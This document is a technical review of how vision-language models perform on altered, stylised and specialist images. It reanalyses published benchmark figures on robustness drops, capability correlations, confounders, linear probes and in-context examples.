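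An RCE of 100% means that the altered picture is no more useful than no picture. The measure is less reliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B has a mean RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which suggests that alterations help it. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies very little on the pictures, but it could easily be chance. The model's average accuracy rose by only about half a point, or fewer than three questions out of 532, which looks much larger when divided by a visual gain of 7.1 points.

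### Darkening, glass blur and upsampling

How bad an altered image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much accuracy the models lose. Reducing brightness to a tenth lowered MMBench accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across the nine models, while a mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels over very short distances, lowered it by 8.1. The darkening figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports a 4.0-point drop for the Qwen models alone, but that is still well below their 7.0-point drop under mild glass blur. Strong JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than a point. The largest drop for any model was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under strong upsampling.

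Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that scrambling or stretching an image disrupts the small squares that the vision encoder divides it into, while darkening leaves the arrangement of pixels inside each square intact. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Familiarity could also explain part of the pattern, since dark and heavily compressed pictures are common online and scrambled ones are not.

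Some of the severity labels are also doubtful. Glass blur lowered the Qwen models' scores by 7.0 points at the mild setting but only 4.1 at the strong one. A stronger setting smooths the image more, which may partly hide the scrambled pixels. The drop from upsampling is also surprising, because enlarging an image removes nothing from it unless the result is cropped.

A bigger problem is that an alteration can change the right answer. If a question asks what is on the left, flipping the picture horizontally makes the old answer wrong, but it is still scored as correct. Inverting the colours does the same to questions about colour. On MMBench, horizontal flips lowered scores by 6.9 points, vertical flips by 10.3 and colour inversion by 10.1, and some of this is probably due to answers that no longer fit the picture. The largest average drop was in MMBench's image style category, where an alteration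 can easily change the style itself. Pairing removes differences in difficulty only if the original answer is still right and the altered picture still contains the information needed to find it.

### Whether better models lose less

The table shows accuracy on the original pictures, mean RCE over all 133 settings and the worst single drop in points.

| Model | MMBench: original | Mean RCE | Worst drop | MMMU-Pro: original | Mean RCE | Worst drop |
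|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 3.5 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 5.2 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 6.5 | 31.7 | 41.0 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 31.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 3.9 | 26.3 | 31.5 | −6.8 | 7.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 4.4 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 6.0 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
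| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 7.7 | 30.5 | 37.3 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 24.2 | 9.9 |

Across the nine models, the Pearson correlation between original accuracy and mean RCE is −0.66 on MMBench, where better models tend to lose less, and +0.37 on MMMU-Pro, where they tend to lose more. These correlations, and the others below, were calculated for this report from the paper's tables. Neither differs from zero at the 5% level, which with nine models requires a correlation above about 0.67 in size. The 95% intervals are −0.92 to 0.01 for MMBench and −0.39 to 0.83 for MMMU-Pro.

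Much of the MMBench correlation comes from a difference between model families. The five Qwen and Molmo models have a mean RCE of 3.5% to 5.5%, compared with 6.0% to 7.7% for the four InternVL and Gemma models. Within each group, the correlation is weak (−0.25 and −0.10). InternVL3.5-8B is more accurate than Qwen3-VL-4B on the original images but loses a larger share of its visual gain. Under strong shot noise, the grain of a picture taken in poor light, Gemma and InternVL lose more than 12 points, while Qwen and Molmo lose less than 6. How each family was built or trained may matter more here than general capability. The worst drop on MMBench is almost unrelated to original accuracy (−0.14).

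Without Gemma, which has low accuracy and by far the highest mean RCE, the positive correlation on MMMU-Pro rises from 0.37 to 0.73. Part of the correlation may be an artefact, because good luck on the original pictures raises both a model's original accuracy and its drop. This effect pushes the correlation upwards on both benchmarks, so it can't explain the negative one on MMBench.

The models' accuracy ranking holds up under the alterations much better than any pattern in how far their accuracy drops. Saxena and colleagues also calculate a mean corruption error, which compares each model's error rate on altered pictures with that of a reference model. Its correlation with original accuracy is about −0.97 on both benchmarks, so the models that make the fewest mistakes on original pictures also make the fewest on altered ones. This strongly supports the ranking claim for these alterations,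 although many of them barely change the picture. The claim that Qwen3-VL-30B is the "most robust" model on MMBench rests on this measure and largely reflects the model's higher accuracy on the original pictures.

Other evidence on the drop claim is also mixed. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), results on another benchmark, MMRobust-Bench, showed only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy across 14 alterations. In Saxena and colleagues' test, larger models lost fewer points on MMBench in all three model families where the researchers could compare sizes. On MMMU-Pro, the same was true of InternVL and Molmo, but larger Qwen models lost more. Each trend rests on only two or three models, and the largest Qwen model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

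### More reasoning, larger drops

Comparing results within one model avoids most of the differences between model families. Saxena and colleagues normally had the models answer with a single letter, but they also asked the Qwen models to reason step by step and tested separate "Thinking" versions trained to do so.

| Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro | Original pictures | Average drop | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
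| Single-letter answer | 35.2 | 0.5 | 34.7 |
| Same model, step-by-step reasoning | 42.0 | 3.1 | 38.9 |
| Thinking version | 50.0 | 3.8 | 46.2 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on altered images by 4 points in the same model and by more than 11 in the Thinking version. It also increased the drop in accuracy from original to altered images, with the worst drop rising from about 9 points to 23 in the Thinking version. This is probably because a model that reasons uses more of the information in a diagram or chart, so its accuracy falls further when the image is damaged. On this test, much of the improvement in general performance carried over to altered images, but it did not make the model less sensitive to the alteration.

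On MMBench, the single-letter answers were already about 90% correct. The Thinking version gained only 0.9 points on original pictures, and the average drop on altered pictures rose from 2.5 to 3.0 points.

### Faces hidden in stylised scenes

Blur and noise are mild compared with many OOD images. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*. They used an image generator to blend celebrity faces and printed words into stylised scenes, such as a Gothic picture or an origami landscape. These pictures, which they call illusions, keep the original layout, so a face's eyes and mouth stay in the same places.

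The model performs three tasks. In matching, it chooses which of four pictures shows the same face or word as an original. In pointing, it sees an altered picture and finds the original in a two-by-two grid. In localisation, it gets the coordinates of the eyes, nose and mouth in the original and marks these features in the altered version. The localisation score is the average overlap between the model's boxes and the true ones.

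The models came from three families, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Anvekar and colleagues say that larger models in a family mostly have a larger language model but nearly the same vision encoder. The results for faces in the Gemma family were as follows.

| Model | Matching: original | Illusion | Pointing: original | Illusion | Localisation: original | Illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
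| Gemma-4B | 24.8 | 25.7 | 45.0 | 28.9 | 99.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-12B | 55.4 | 32.3 | 84.8 | 40.0 | 99.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-27B | 78.2 | 43.2 | 71.5 | 31.4 | 99.6 | 25.9 |
| People | 100 | 89.1 | 100 | 87.6 | 95.7 | 81.9 |

Anvekar and colleagues conclude that robustness does not rise steadily with model size, citing Gemma-12B as more brittle than Gemma-4B. The matching results are poor evidence for this. On the originals, Gemma-4B already scores the 25% expected from guessing, so it cannot drop much further. The larger models lose more points but still score higher on the illusions. The scores on originals are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/101, which suggests about 100 questions and a standard error of around 5 points.

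In localisation, the larger Gemma models' bigger drops may reflect instruction following more than vision. All three models score above 99% on the original images, which makes their drops easier to compare, and the drop grows with model size from 38 points to 48 and then 74. But the prompt contains the true boxes, which are the same for the illusion as for the original, so a model can score almost 100% by copying the coordinates without using the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model tested, scored 85.3% on the illusions, higher than people did, although it was close to guessing at matching and pointing. The prompt also tells models to return an empty list if they cannot locate any feature with confidence. A larger model that follows this instruction loses all its marks for a hidden face, while a smaller one that copies the boxes keeps them.

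Pointing avoids the copying problem. Across the eight models without a thinking mode, accuracy on original faces and accuracy on illusion faces have a correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.99), so the ranking holds well here too. Whether better models lose more accuracy on the illusion faces depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-VL-72B falls by 50 points, from 98.3% to 48.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B falls by 35, from 64.8% to 29.8%. But the larger model keeps about 32% of its accuracy above the 25% guessing level, while the smaller one keeps only 12%.

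No model came close to human scores on the illusions in matching or pointing. The human scores come from only two annotators and 100 samples per dataset, but the gap of about 40 points between people and the best model is far too large for the small sample to explain.

### Cartoon versions and the step to other sensors

Changing a picture's style can also have very little effect. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models rely on common sense instead of the picture, using scenes such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. An image generator drew each scene in photorealistic, illustrated and cartoon styles. One test asks whether an object is present, and another about the odd detail, such as what the statue is holding.

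| Model | Object: photorealistic | Illustrated | Cartoon | Odd detail: photorealistic | Illustrated | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 70.5 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 95.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 52.4 | 47.3 | 48.0 |

Style barely affected object recognition. On the odd detail, the best model lost the least and the worst lost the most, as the drop claim predicts, but with only three models this is only suggestive. LLaVA-NeXT's 4.4-point loss from photorealistic to cartoon has a margin of error of about 5 points, if the 2,274 generated scenes that passed checking are spread evenly over the styles.

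The pictures are also less closely matched than in the other studies. The three styles share a text description and the same statements, but each picture was generated separately, so the composition can differ. Three reviewers then checked each picture individually, and could keep a scene's cartoons but reject its photorealistic versions. Lee and colleagues also found little effect of style on their two remaining tests, but style could hardly have mattered there because one test uses a separate, ordinary picture and the other describes the scene in words.

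Cartoons and altered photographs still show a scene in visible light. Brightness means something different in an infrared image or an X-ray, and the model may have to learn what it means before it can answer. Results from altered photographs are therefore much better evidence about how performance drops vary between models than about performance on unfamiliar sensors. None of these studies includes a paired test for sensors.

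## Whether the correlation comes from one shared ability

Models that do well on ordinary images usually do well on sketches and altered photographs too. One explanation is that both kinds of test measure the same ability. If so, a new out-of-distribution benchmark would add little information beyond a general benchmark.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a general way to check for this. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on AI safety. They applied the method to safety benchmarks, but it works for any benchmark meant to measure something distinct from general capability.

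### Building a capability score

The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 text benchmarks, including exam questions and school mathematics. They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more.

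The second step is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and it serves as the capability score:

$$C_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s standardised score on benchmark *j*, and *w* is the benchmark's weight. If three benchmarks correlate equally with one another, each has a weight of 1/√3, or 0.577. A model that scores 1, 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on them then has a capability score of 0.577 × 3 = 1.73. In the actual data, capability scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

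The last step is to test the same models on the new benchmark and calculate the Spearman correlation between those results and the capability scores. This is the capabilities correlation, which Ren and colleagues give as a percentage.

The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among chat models, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A new benchmark with a correlation near that level is related to general capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks are to one another. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low. By these standards, the substitute coefficient of about 0.71 for MultiTrust's sensor task is high.

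The figures of 70.8% and 67.5% are largely the same finding. If *b* benchmarks all have correlation *r* with each other, the first component explains a share

$$\frac{1+(b-1)r}{b}$$

of the variance, which is 70.2% for *b* = 12 and *r* = 0.675. The 40% threshold is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it strictly. The 95% interval around a measured 40% runs from about 1% to 68%, so it includes the average for capability benchmarks.

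*Safetywashing* does not report a capabilities correlation for artistic styles, unusual sensors or corruptions such as blur. Its closest test is ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify. The paper uses ImageNet accuracy as the capability score for vision models, and this score has a 97.9% correlation with ImageNet-A accuracy. The models range from small mobile networks to large vision transformers, which makes a high correlation more likely. OODBench's hard items, by contrast, showed almost no correlation across ten models of more similar ability.

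### How the metric can decide the answer

Ren and colleagues' results on calibration show how much depends on the choice of metric. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answer and *a* its accuracy at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

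$$\text{Brier} = E[(a-c)^2] + E[a(1-a)]$$

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second depends on accuracy and shrinks as a model approaches 100%. Lower is better for both measures in this invented example:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| R | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

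Q is perfectly calibrated and R is overconfident, but R has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Among the vision models in *Safetywashing*, the Brier score correlated 98.5% with accuracy, while calibration error correlated only 15.2% (with both scales reversed so that higher is better). Whether calibration appears to be almost entirely a matter of capability or to have little to do with it therefore depends on which measure is used.

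OOD score and robustness drop are related in much the same way, since the OOD score is the ID score minus the drop. If the drop is unrelated to the ID score, the correlation between ID and OOD scores is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{ID}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ID}^2+\sigma_{drop}^2}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation across models. If ID scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and drops one of 4, this gives 10/√116 = 0.93. In the same data, OOD score therefore has a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary performance and the drop has a correlation of zero.

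Similarly, in the tests on altered images, error followed original accuracy almost exactly, but the share of visual gain that models lost did not. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for compact multimodal models, found almost no relation between a model's score for holding up under pressure from the user and the number of questions it had first answered correctly (*r* = 0.19 across 42 models).

A low correlation for the drop can also be due to noise, because a drop is the difference between two imperfect measurements. If both scores have the same spread, a reliability of *R* and a correlation of *r* with each other, the reliability of the drop is

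$$\frac{R-r}{1-r}$$

With *R* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.90, only half of the variation in drops is real, and the noise in the rest pulls any correlation with capability towards zero. The drop is still the right measure for testing the drop claim, but measuring it reliably takes many more questions per model than measuring the OOD score does.

### Perception, reasoning and instruction following

Recent analyses of multimodal benchmarks mostly find one large general component and several smaller, more specific ones. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) examined 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and physical understanding. The first component explained 55.2% of the variance. It had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a general capability score built from nine other benchmarks, including tests of document reading and text-only knowledge.

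They then removed the part of each spatial benchmark's scores that the general score predicted and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs correlated above 0.5 fell from 34 of 66 to 6. The correlation between two benchmarks that ask the model to point to a location fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, while the correlation between a test of reasoning for robots and one of spatial relations fell from 0.73 to 0.20. General capability therefore accounts for about half of the average correlation, and some pairs share a more specific skill.

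A measure from Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimates how many separate dimensions a set of scores contains:

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Here *λ* is the share of variance that each component explains. The result is 1 if one component explains all the variance and 4 if four components explain it equally. For six scores on a leaderboard for text models, the result was 1.7. For the 12 spatial benchmarks, it can be at most about 3.1, because the first component explains 55.2% of the variance.

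A model can perceive well but follow instructions poorly. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 open models on 13 document tasks. One small model, dots.ocr, scored 75.6 on transcribing text but 0.3 on listing the names in a document, because it answered every request with the same page-layout format. Across all models, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 once the researchers held overall quality constant.

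Their main table lists 22 open models, one from each family, which allows a more direct comparison. The transcription task tests reading. The summary task mainly tests instruction following, because the summary has to meet a stated constraint, such as a maximum length. Questions about figures and charts require some of both, and often reasoning too. The correlations below were calculated from the published scores.

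| Tasks compared | *r* |
|---|---|
| Transcription and constrained summaries | 0.13 |
| Transcription and questions about figures | 0.61 |
| Constrained summaries and questions about figures | 0.58 |

Three of the 22 models specialize in transcription, and without them the first correlation rises to 0.42. So perception and instruction following are probably related in general-purpose models, but far from identical. For text models, Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 57.8% for a test of simple instructions and 16.1% for one in which users try to persuade the model to abandon its rules.

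Reasoning and perception also seem to be partly separate. *DatBench* (2026) found that scores on general visual question answering and mathematics had a correlation of 0.76 across 26 models, and concluded that benchmarks such as MMBench mainly test abstract reasoning. Using more computation to answer improved reasoning but made perception worse.

Training experiments are stronger evidence than correlations because they change one thing at a time. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), removing perception-focused tuning data caused the largest losses on perception-heavy benchmarks and smaller losses on reasoning tasks. The paper attributes visual reasoning mainly to what the language model learned from text. A capability score based mostly on reasoning tests could therefore correlate differently with OOD performance than one based on object recognition.

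None of these analyses establishes whether sketches, infrared pictures or blurred photographs belong with perception or form a separate factor. The closest evidence comes from specialised subjects. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on 24 tasks with biological images and found an average correlation of 0.749 between tasks in the same group and 0.534 between tasks in different groups. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.96 between one of its visual subtests and a medical benchmark, but this is the highest of 260 coefficients (20 subtests by 13 benchmarks) and is likely to be too high by chance.

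A large first component also doesn't prove that there is a single shared ability. Principal component analysis always produces a first component, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the method, unlike a latent factor model, is not a testable account of the data. The first component could also be large because developers with more money and data improve many separate abilities at once.

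### Holding instruction following constant

Partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related among models that are equal on a third. For OOD score *x*, perception *y* and instruction following *z*, it is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

This is equivalent to predicting *x* and *y* from *z* with straight lines and correlating the prediction errors.

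Suppose OOD score has a correlation of 0.6 with perception, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with instruction following. The partial correlation between OOD score and perception, controlling for instruction following, is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.22, so instruction following accounts for most of the original correlation. If the two correlations with instruction following were only 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and instruction following would account for little of the original correlation.

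With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. Controlling for an imperfect test of instruction following also removes too little of that ability's influence. If the test had a reliability of 0.8 and the other two scores were free of error, each score's true correlation with instruction following would be 0.7/√0.8 = 0.78, and the partial correlation would be about zero.

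Controlling for instruction-following scores can also remove some real differences in perception, because many multimodal instruction-following tests require the model to interpret the image correctly. A text-only test would be a better control.

Controlling for a score that depends on both abilities can also make the correlation between them negative. In the document data, holding the figure-question score constant changes the correlation between transcription and constrained summaries from 0.13 to −0.34. Among models with the same score on figures, those that read less well must be better at something else. Similarly, Navasardyan and Davtyan found that the correlation between a test of spatial reasoning in video and a test of perception across several images fell from 0.002 to −0.363 after they removed general capability. They interpret this as a trade-off between the two skills, but the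 control could have produced it.

In the 2023 BenchLMM results, scores on artistic and sensor images have a Pearson correlation of 0.79 across the nine models with complete scores. The correlation falls to 0.62 with the photograph score held constant, which suggests that the two scores have something in common beyond performance on ordinary photographs. But without MiniGPT4-v2, which did unusually badly on both, the partial correlation is only 0.17, and nine models are too few to settle the question.

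### Confounders and how to check for them

**Models from one family.** Related models make the interval too narrow, as with MultiTrust's 21 models, and can also move the coefficient in either direction if one family is large. Among Gabburo and colleagues' 45 models, family explained 85% of the variance in average score, and parameter count explained 41%. Some of the 85% comes from having many families. If the families are the 22 in the main table, labels assigned at random would explain about 48%, and family explains about 71% after adjustment for this. Researchers can check the effect of related models by keeping one model per family, or by resampling whole families when they calculate the interval.

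A recent model usually has more training data, a better training method and often a better encoder. These can all raise both general and OOD scores, which inflates the correlation even if neither ability contributes to the other. Comparing models of similar age and size can test for this. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test had a correlation of about 0.50 across 4,576 text models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188, and identified model size as the confounder. Holding release date constant also removes some real progress, so the result applies only to models of the same age.

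**Format errors.** If a grader cannot read some of a model's answers, the model loses marks on both tests, and the correlation rises. Suppose each score is the share of readable answers multiplied by an ability, and the two abilities are unrelated. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the scores is

$$r = \frac{V_{format}}{V_{format}+V_{ability}}$$

where *V* is the variance across models. With equal variances, format errors alone produce a correlation of 0.5. If they affect only one of the tests, as with dots.ocr, they usually lower the correlation instead. Gabburo and colleagues report with each score whether the answer was readable and whether it was cut off. Recalculating the correlation without the unreadable answers would show how much they matter.

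Two tests can also favour the same models because the same style of answer scores well on both. A Qwen model wrote most of the reference answers for the document benchmark. Other Qwen models outscored non-Qwen models of equal size by an average of 8.7 points on tasks that compare wording with those references, and by 2.7 points on tasks that do not. This kind of bias generally inflates correlations between tests that share a grader or reference style. Using a second grader, or questions with a single numerical answer, is a reasonable way to check for it.

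**Ceilings and narrow ranges.** If most models score close to 100%, or have similar capability, small errors can change their order and the correlation falls. For a linear relation with constant scatter, changing the spread of capability by a factor *u* changes a correlation *r* to

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.70 to 0.44, and doubling it raises the correlation to 0.89. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern when they compared the 50 best and 50 worst models on MMBench. Most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the weaker models, but the correlations were noticeably lower among the stronger ones. They advise leaving out models that do badly at everything. Reporting the correlation separately for the stronger half, with a plot of the scores, would also reveal most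 ceiling effects.

Three of these problems usually inflate the correlation: differences between generations, format errors that affect both tests, and shared grading. A high coefficient from a wide mix of early models is therefore weaker evidence for a shared ability than it looks. If the coefficient is low among ten similar models, that is also weak evidence that no shared ability exists.

### Whether a high correlation makes a benchmark useless

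If an OOD benchmark ranks models almost exactly as MMBench does, there is little reason to run it just to rank models. Ren and colleagues argue that a property with a high capabilities correlation will probably improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do better to work on other problems.

But a benchmark with a high correlation can still show how far models fall short. In the test with faces hidden in stylised scenes, the models largely kept their order, but even the best scored far below people. A hospital or car manufacturer needs to know about such a gap, and MMBench would not show it.

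Overlap can also be useful for ranking. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which examines text benchmarks, notes that redundancy can reduce the variance of an evaluation. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since it may come from noise or irrelevant questions. When Zhang and colleagues removed general image questions from a mathematics benchmark, its correlation with other mathematics benchmarks rose.

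The slope matters as well as the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 1, and every 10-point gain in general capability comes with a 5-point gain on infrared images. A model that scores 70 on capability and 60 on infrared images would reach only 75 on infrared images by the time it scored 100 on capability. If safe use required 90 on infrared images, general improvement would not be enough.

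## Where recognition of unusual images fails inside the model

To find out why a model gets an X-ray wrong, some researchers test or replace individual parts of the model, and others control which images it trains on.

### From cartoons to tissue slides

In *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models, mostly from 2023, on 20 sets of images. Eleven of the sets show mostly everyday subjects in various styles and settings, and the other nine contain medical or molecular images. The study appeared at a conference in 2025 as *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*. This Zhang is not the one behind *MultiTrust*.

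PACS, one of the eleven datasets, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Nine of the 14 models scored above 96% on it, including LLaVA, GPT-4V and Gemini. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, which have only two categories, LLaVA scored 50.8%, Gemini 50.2% and GPT-4V 46.2%, about what guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues describe the results on all nine specialist sets as near random. They suggest that the models do well on the familiar styles because their training data may have included those styles.

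"Near random" is slightly too strong, since GPT-4V reached 53.0% on HAM10000, which has seven kinds of skin lesion. The number of possible answers also matters. Satellite images belong to the first group of datasets, but no model exceeded 26.8% on them, and models had to choose among dozens of categories instead of the seven in PACS.

These scores also show that a correlation can arise even when most models lack the ability being tested. Across the 12 text-generating models with complete results, the average on the first eleven sets has a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average on the nine specialist sets (95% interval 0.12 to 0.89, calculated from the published tables), but hardly any of these models could read the specialist images. Kosmos-2, which came last in both groups, scored zero on seven of the nine specialist sets, which is far worse than guessing and almost certainly means that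 its answers were unusable. Without Kosmos-2, the correlation is 0.55 and its interval includes zero.

### Misread words, missing details or a missing link

Zhang and colleagues name three possible causes of failure. If a model fails to identify a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, it might not understand the word (semantic misinterpretation), its encoder might not extract the relevant details from the image (insufficient visual feature extraction), or it might have both but never have learned to connect them (mapping deficiency).

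A test of the first explanation added an introduction to each prompt that described the field, the expertise required and the typical appearance of each category. This should have helped if the models had misunderstood the category names. The largest average gain over the nine specialist sets was only 3.7 points, for Gemini (recalculated from the separate scores), and GPT-4V's average fell from 38.3% to 19.8%.

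The fall makes the test harder to interpret. With the longer prompt, GPT-4V scored 5.0% on one of the two-category molecular sets. A model that answered every question in the right form could hardly score that low unless it reliably chose the wrong answer, so the added text probably led to more refusals or unreadable replies, which could have hidden a gain in understanding. Some individual scores rose sharply, such as LLaVA's on skin lesions (by 25.8 points) and Gemini's on CT scans (by 19.9), but the prompts didn't bring any model close to reliable performance across the specialist sets.

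To test the second explanation, the researchers used a linear probe. They left CLIP's encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict the correct labels from its image features. If the probe classifies new images accurately, the features must contain information that separates the categories.

| Images | GPT-4V | Gemini | CLIP without training | CLIP with linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
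| CT scans (COVID) | 43.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 83.0 |
| Chest X-rays (COVID) | 23.9 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 5.7 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 74.0 |
| Skin lesions | 53.0 | 41.0 | 21.9 | 84.0 |
| Molecules (assay) | 42.1 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 76.0 |
| Satellite images | 22.0 | 26.8 | 21.1 | 100.0 |

The probes score much higher, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature extraction is unlikely to be the bottleneck. They argue that CLIP's features are weaker than those of most modern multimodal models, so those models' encoders should capture at least as much information. The result applies fairly directly to open models that use CLIP's encoder, but it is only indirect evidence about GPT-4V and Gemini, whose encoders outsiders cannot examine.

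The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled images of the same kind as those in the test. It could have used incidental clues, such as differences between the hospitals that supplied healthy and infected scans. A perfect score on satellite images from dozens of categories is hard to believe and may mean that very similar pictures appeared in the training and test sets. The 76% on molecules would be unimpressive if the same answer was correct for three quarters of them. The results on scans and skin lesions are better evidence that useful information was present.

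Zhang and colleagues found little support for the first two explanations, so they favour the third. Their argument is partly by elimination, but they could also test the explanation, because if it is right, a few labelled examples should supply some of the missing links.

### A few labelled examples in the prompt

In-context learning means putting solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4V and Gemini two, four or eight labelled images from the target domain before each test image. They simplified the tests for this experiment and used equal numbers of images from each category.

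| Images | GPT-4V: no examples | Eight examples | Gemini: no examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 63.4 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 98.9 |
| Chest X-rays (COVID) | 44.9 | 91.7 | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| Skin lesions | 53.9 | 74.2 | 54.0 | 72.2 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 69.2 | 75.1 | 53.5 | 68.0 |
| CT scans (COVID) | 44.3 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 79.0 |
| Tissue slides | 48.4 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
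| Molecules (assay) | 44.7 | 27.2 | 50.3 | 45.3 |

The gains on skin lesions and COVID X-rays are strong evidence that the encoders had extracted useful features, since the examples could not have improved the encoders. The results for tissue slides and molecules are different. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging whether a molecule is active takes more knowledge than a few examples can provide. They also report no probe for tissue slides, so poor features remain a possible explanation there.

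Some of the gains may come from examples showing the model what form the answer should take and which answers are possible, rather than from new links between features and concepts. The simplified tests suggest this effect can be large, since GPT-4V scored 5.7% on the NIH X-rays in the original test and 69.2% in the simplified one before it received any examples.

The models seem to do more than pick the example that looks most like the test image. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by taking examples from a related domain, such as different camera sites, and these gave most of the benefit of examples from the target domain. Eight related examples raised GPT-4V's accuracy on wildlife images by 28.8 points, compared with 36.6 for target-domain examples. On skin lesions, the gains were 13.9 and 20.3 points for GPT-4V, while Gemini gained 18.2 either way.

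Unbalanced examples were less useful to Gemini. With four examples from each category, it scored 82.8% on the COVID X-rays. With six from one category and two from the other, it scored 69.9% or 74.5%, depending on which category was more common. The lower score is below the 74.0% it scored with no examples. GPT-4V's results were less consistent, and its accuracy on the same X-rays rose to 95.8% with one of the unbalanced sets.

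In a harsher test, the examples contained a misleading clue. The examples of each category came from only one domain, and the test images reversed the pairing. For instance, the examples might show only photographed dogs and sketched cats, while the test showed only sketched dogs and photographed cats. With two such examples, GPT-4V's accuracy on coloured digits fell from 89.6% to 49.0%, but with eight it recovered to 80.3%. On DomainNet, a collection of six visual styles, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 73.0% with two examples and rose to 97.0% with eight. The clue did more damage with two examples than with eight, although it was equally misleading in both cases.

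### Probing and replacing the parts

Other studies have also found information in the encoder that the model's answers don't reflect. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), linear probes on the encoders of two small models reached at least 99.47% on tasks such as counting the points where two lines cross, which the complete models often got wrong. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested judgements of how far a textured surface slants away from the viewer. A probe on the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B accounted for 83% of the variation in physical slant, but the model's answers were poor. The study attributes the failure to the stage where the language model reads the visual tokens. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) describes several more cases, including one in which direct readouts from the encoder beat the complete model on tasks centred on vision.

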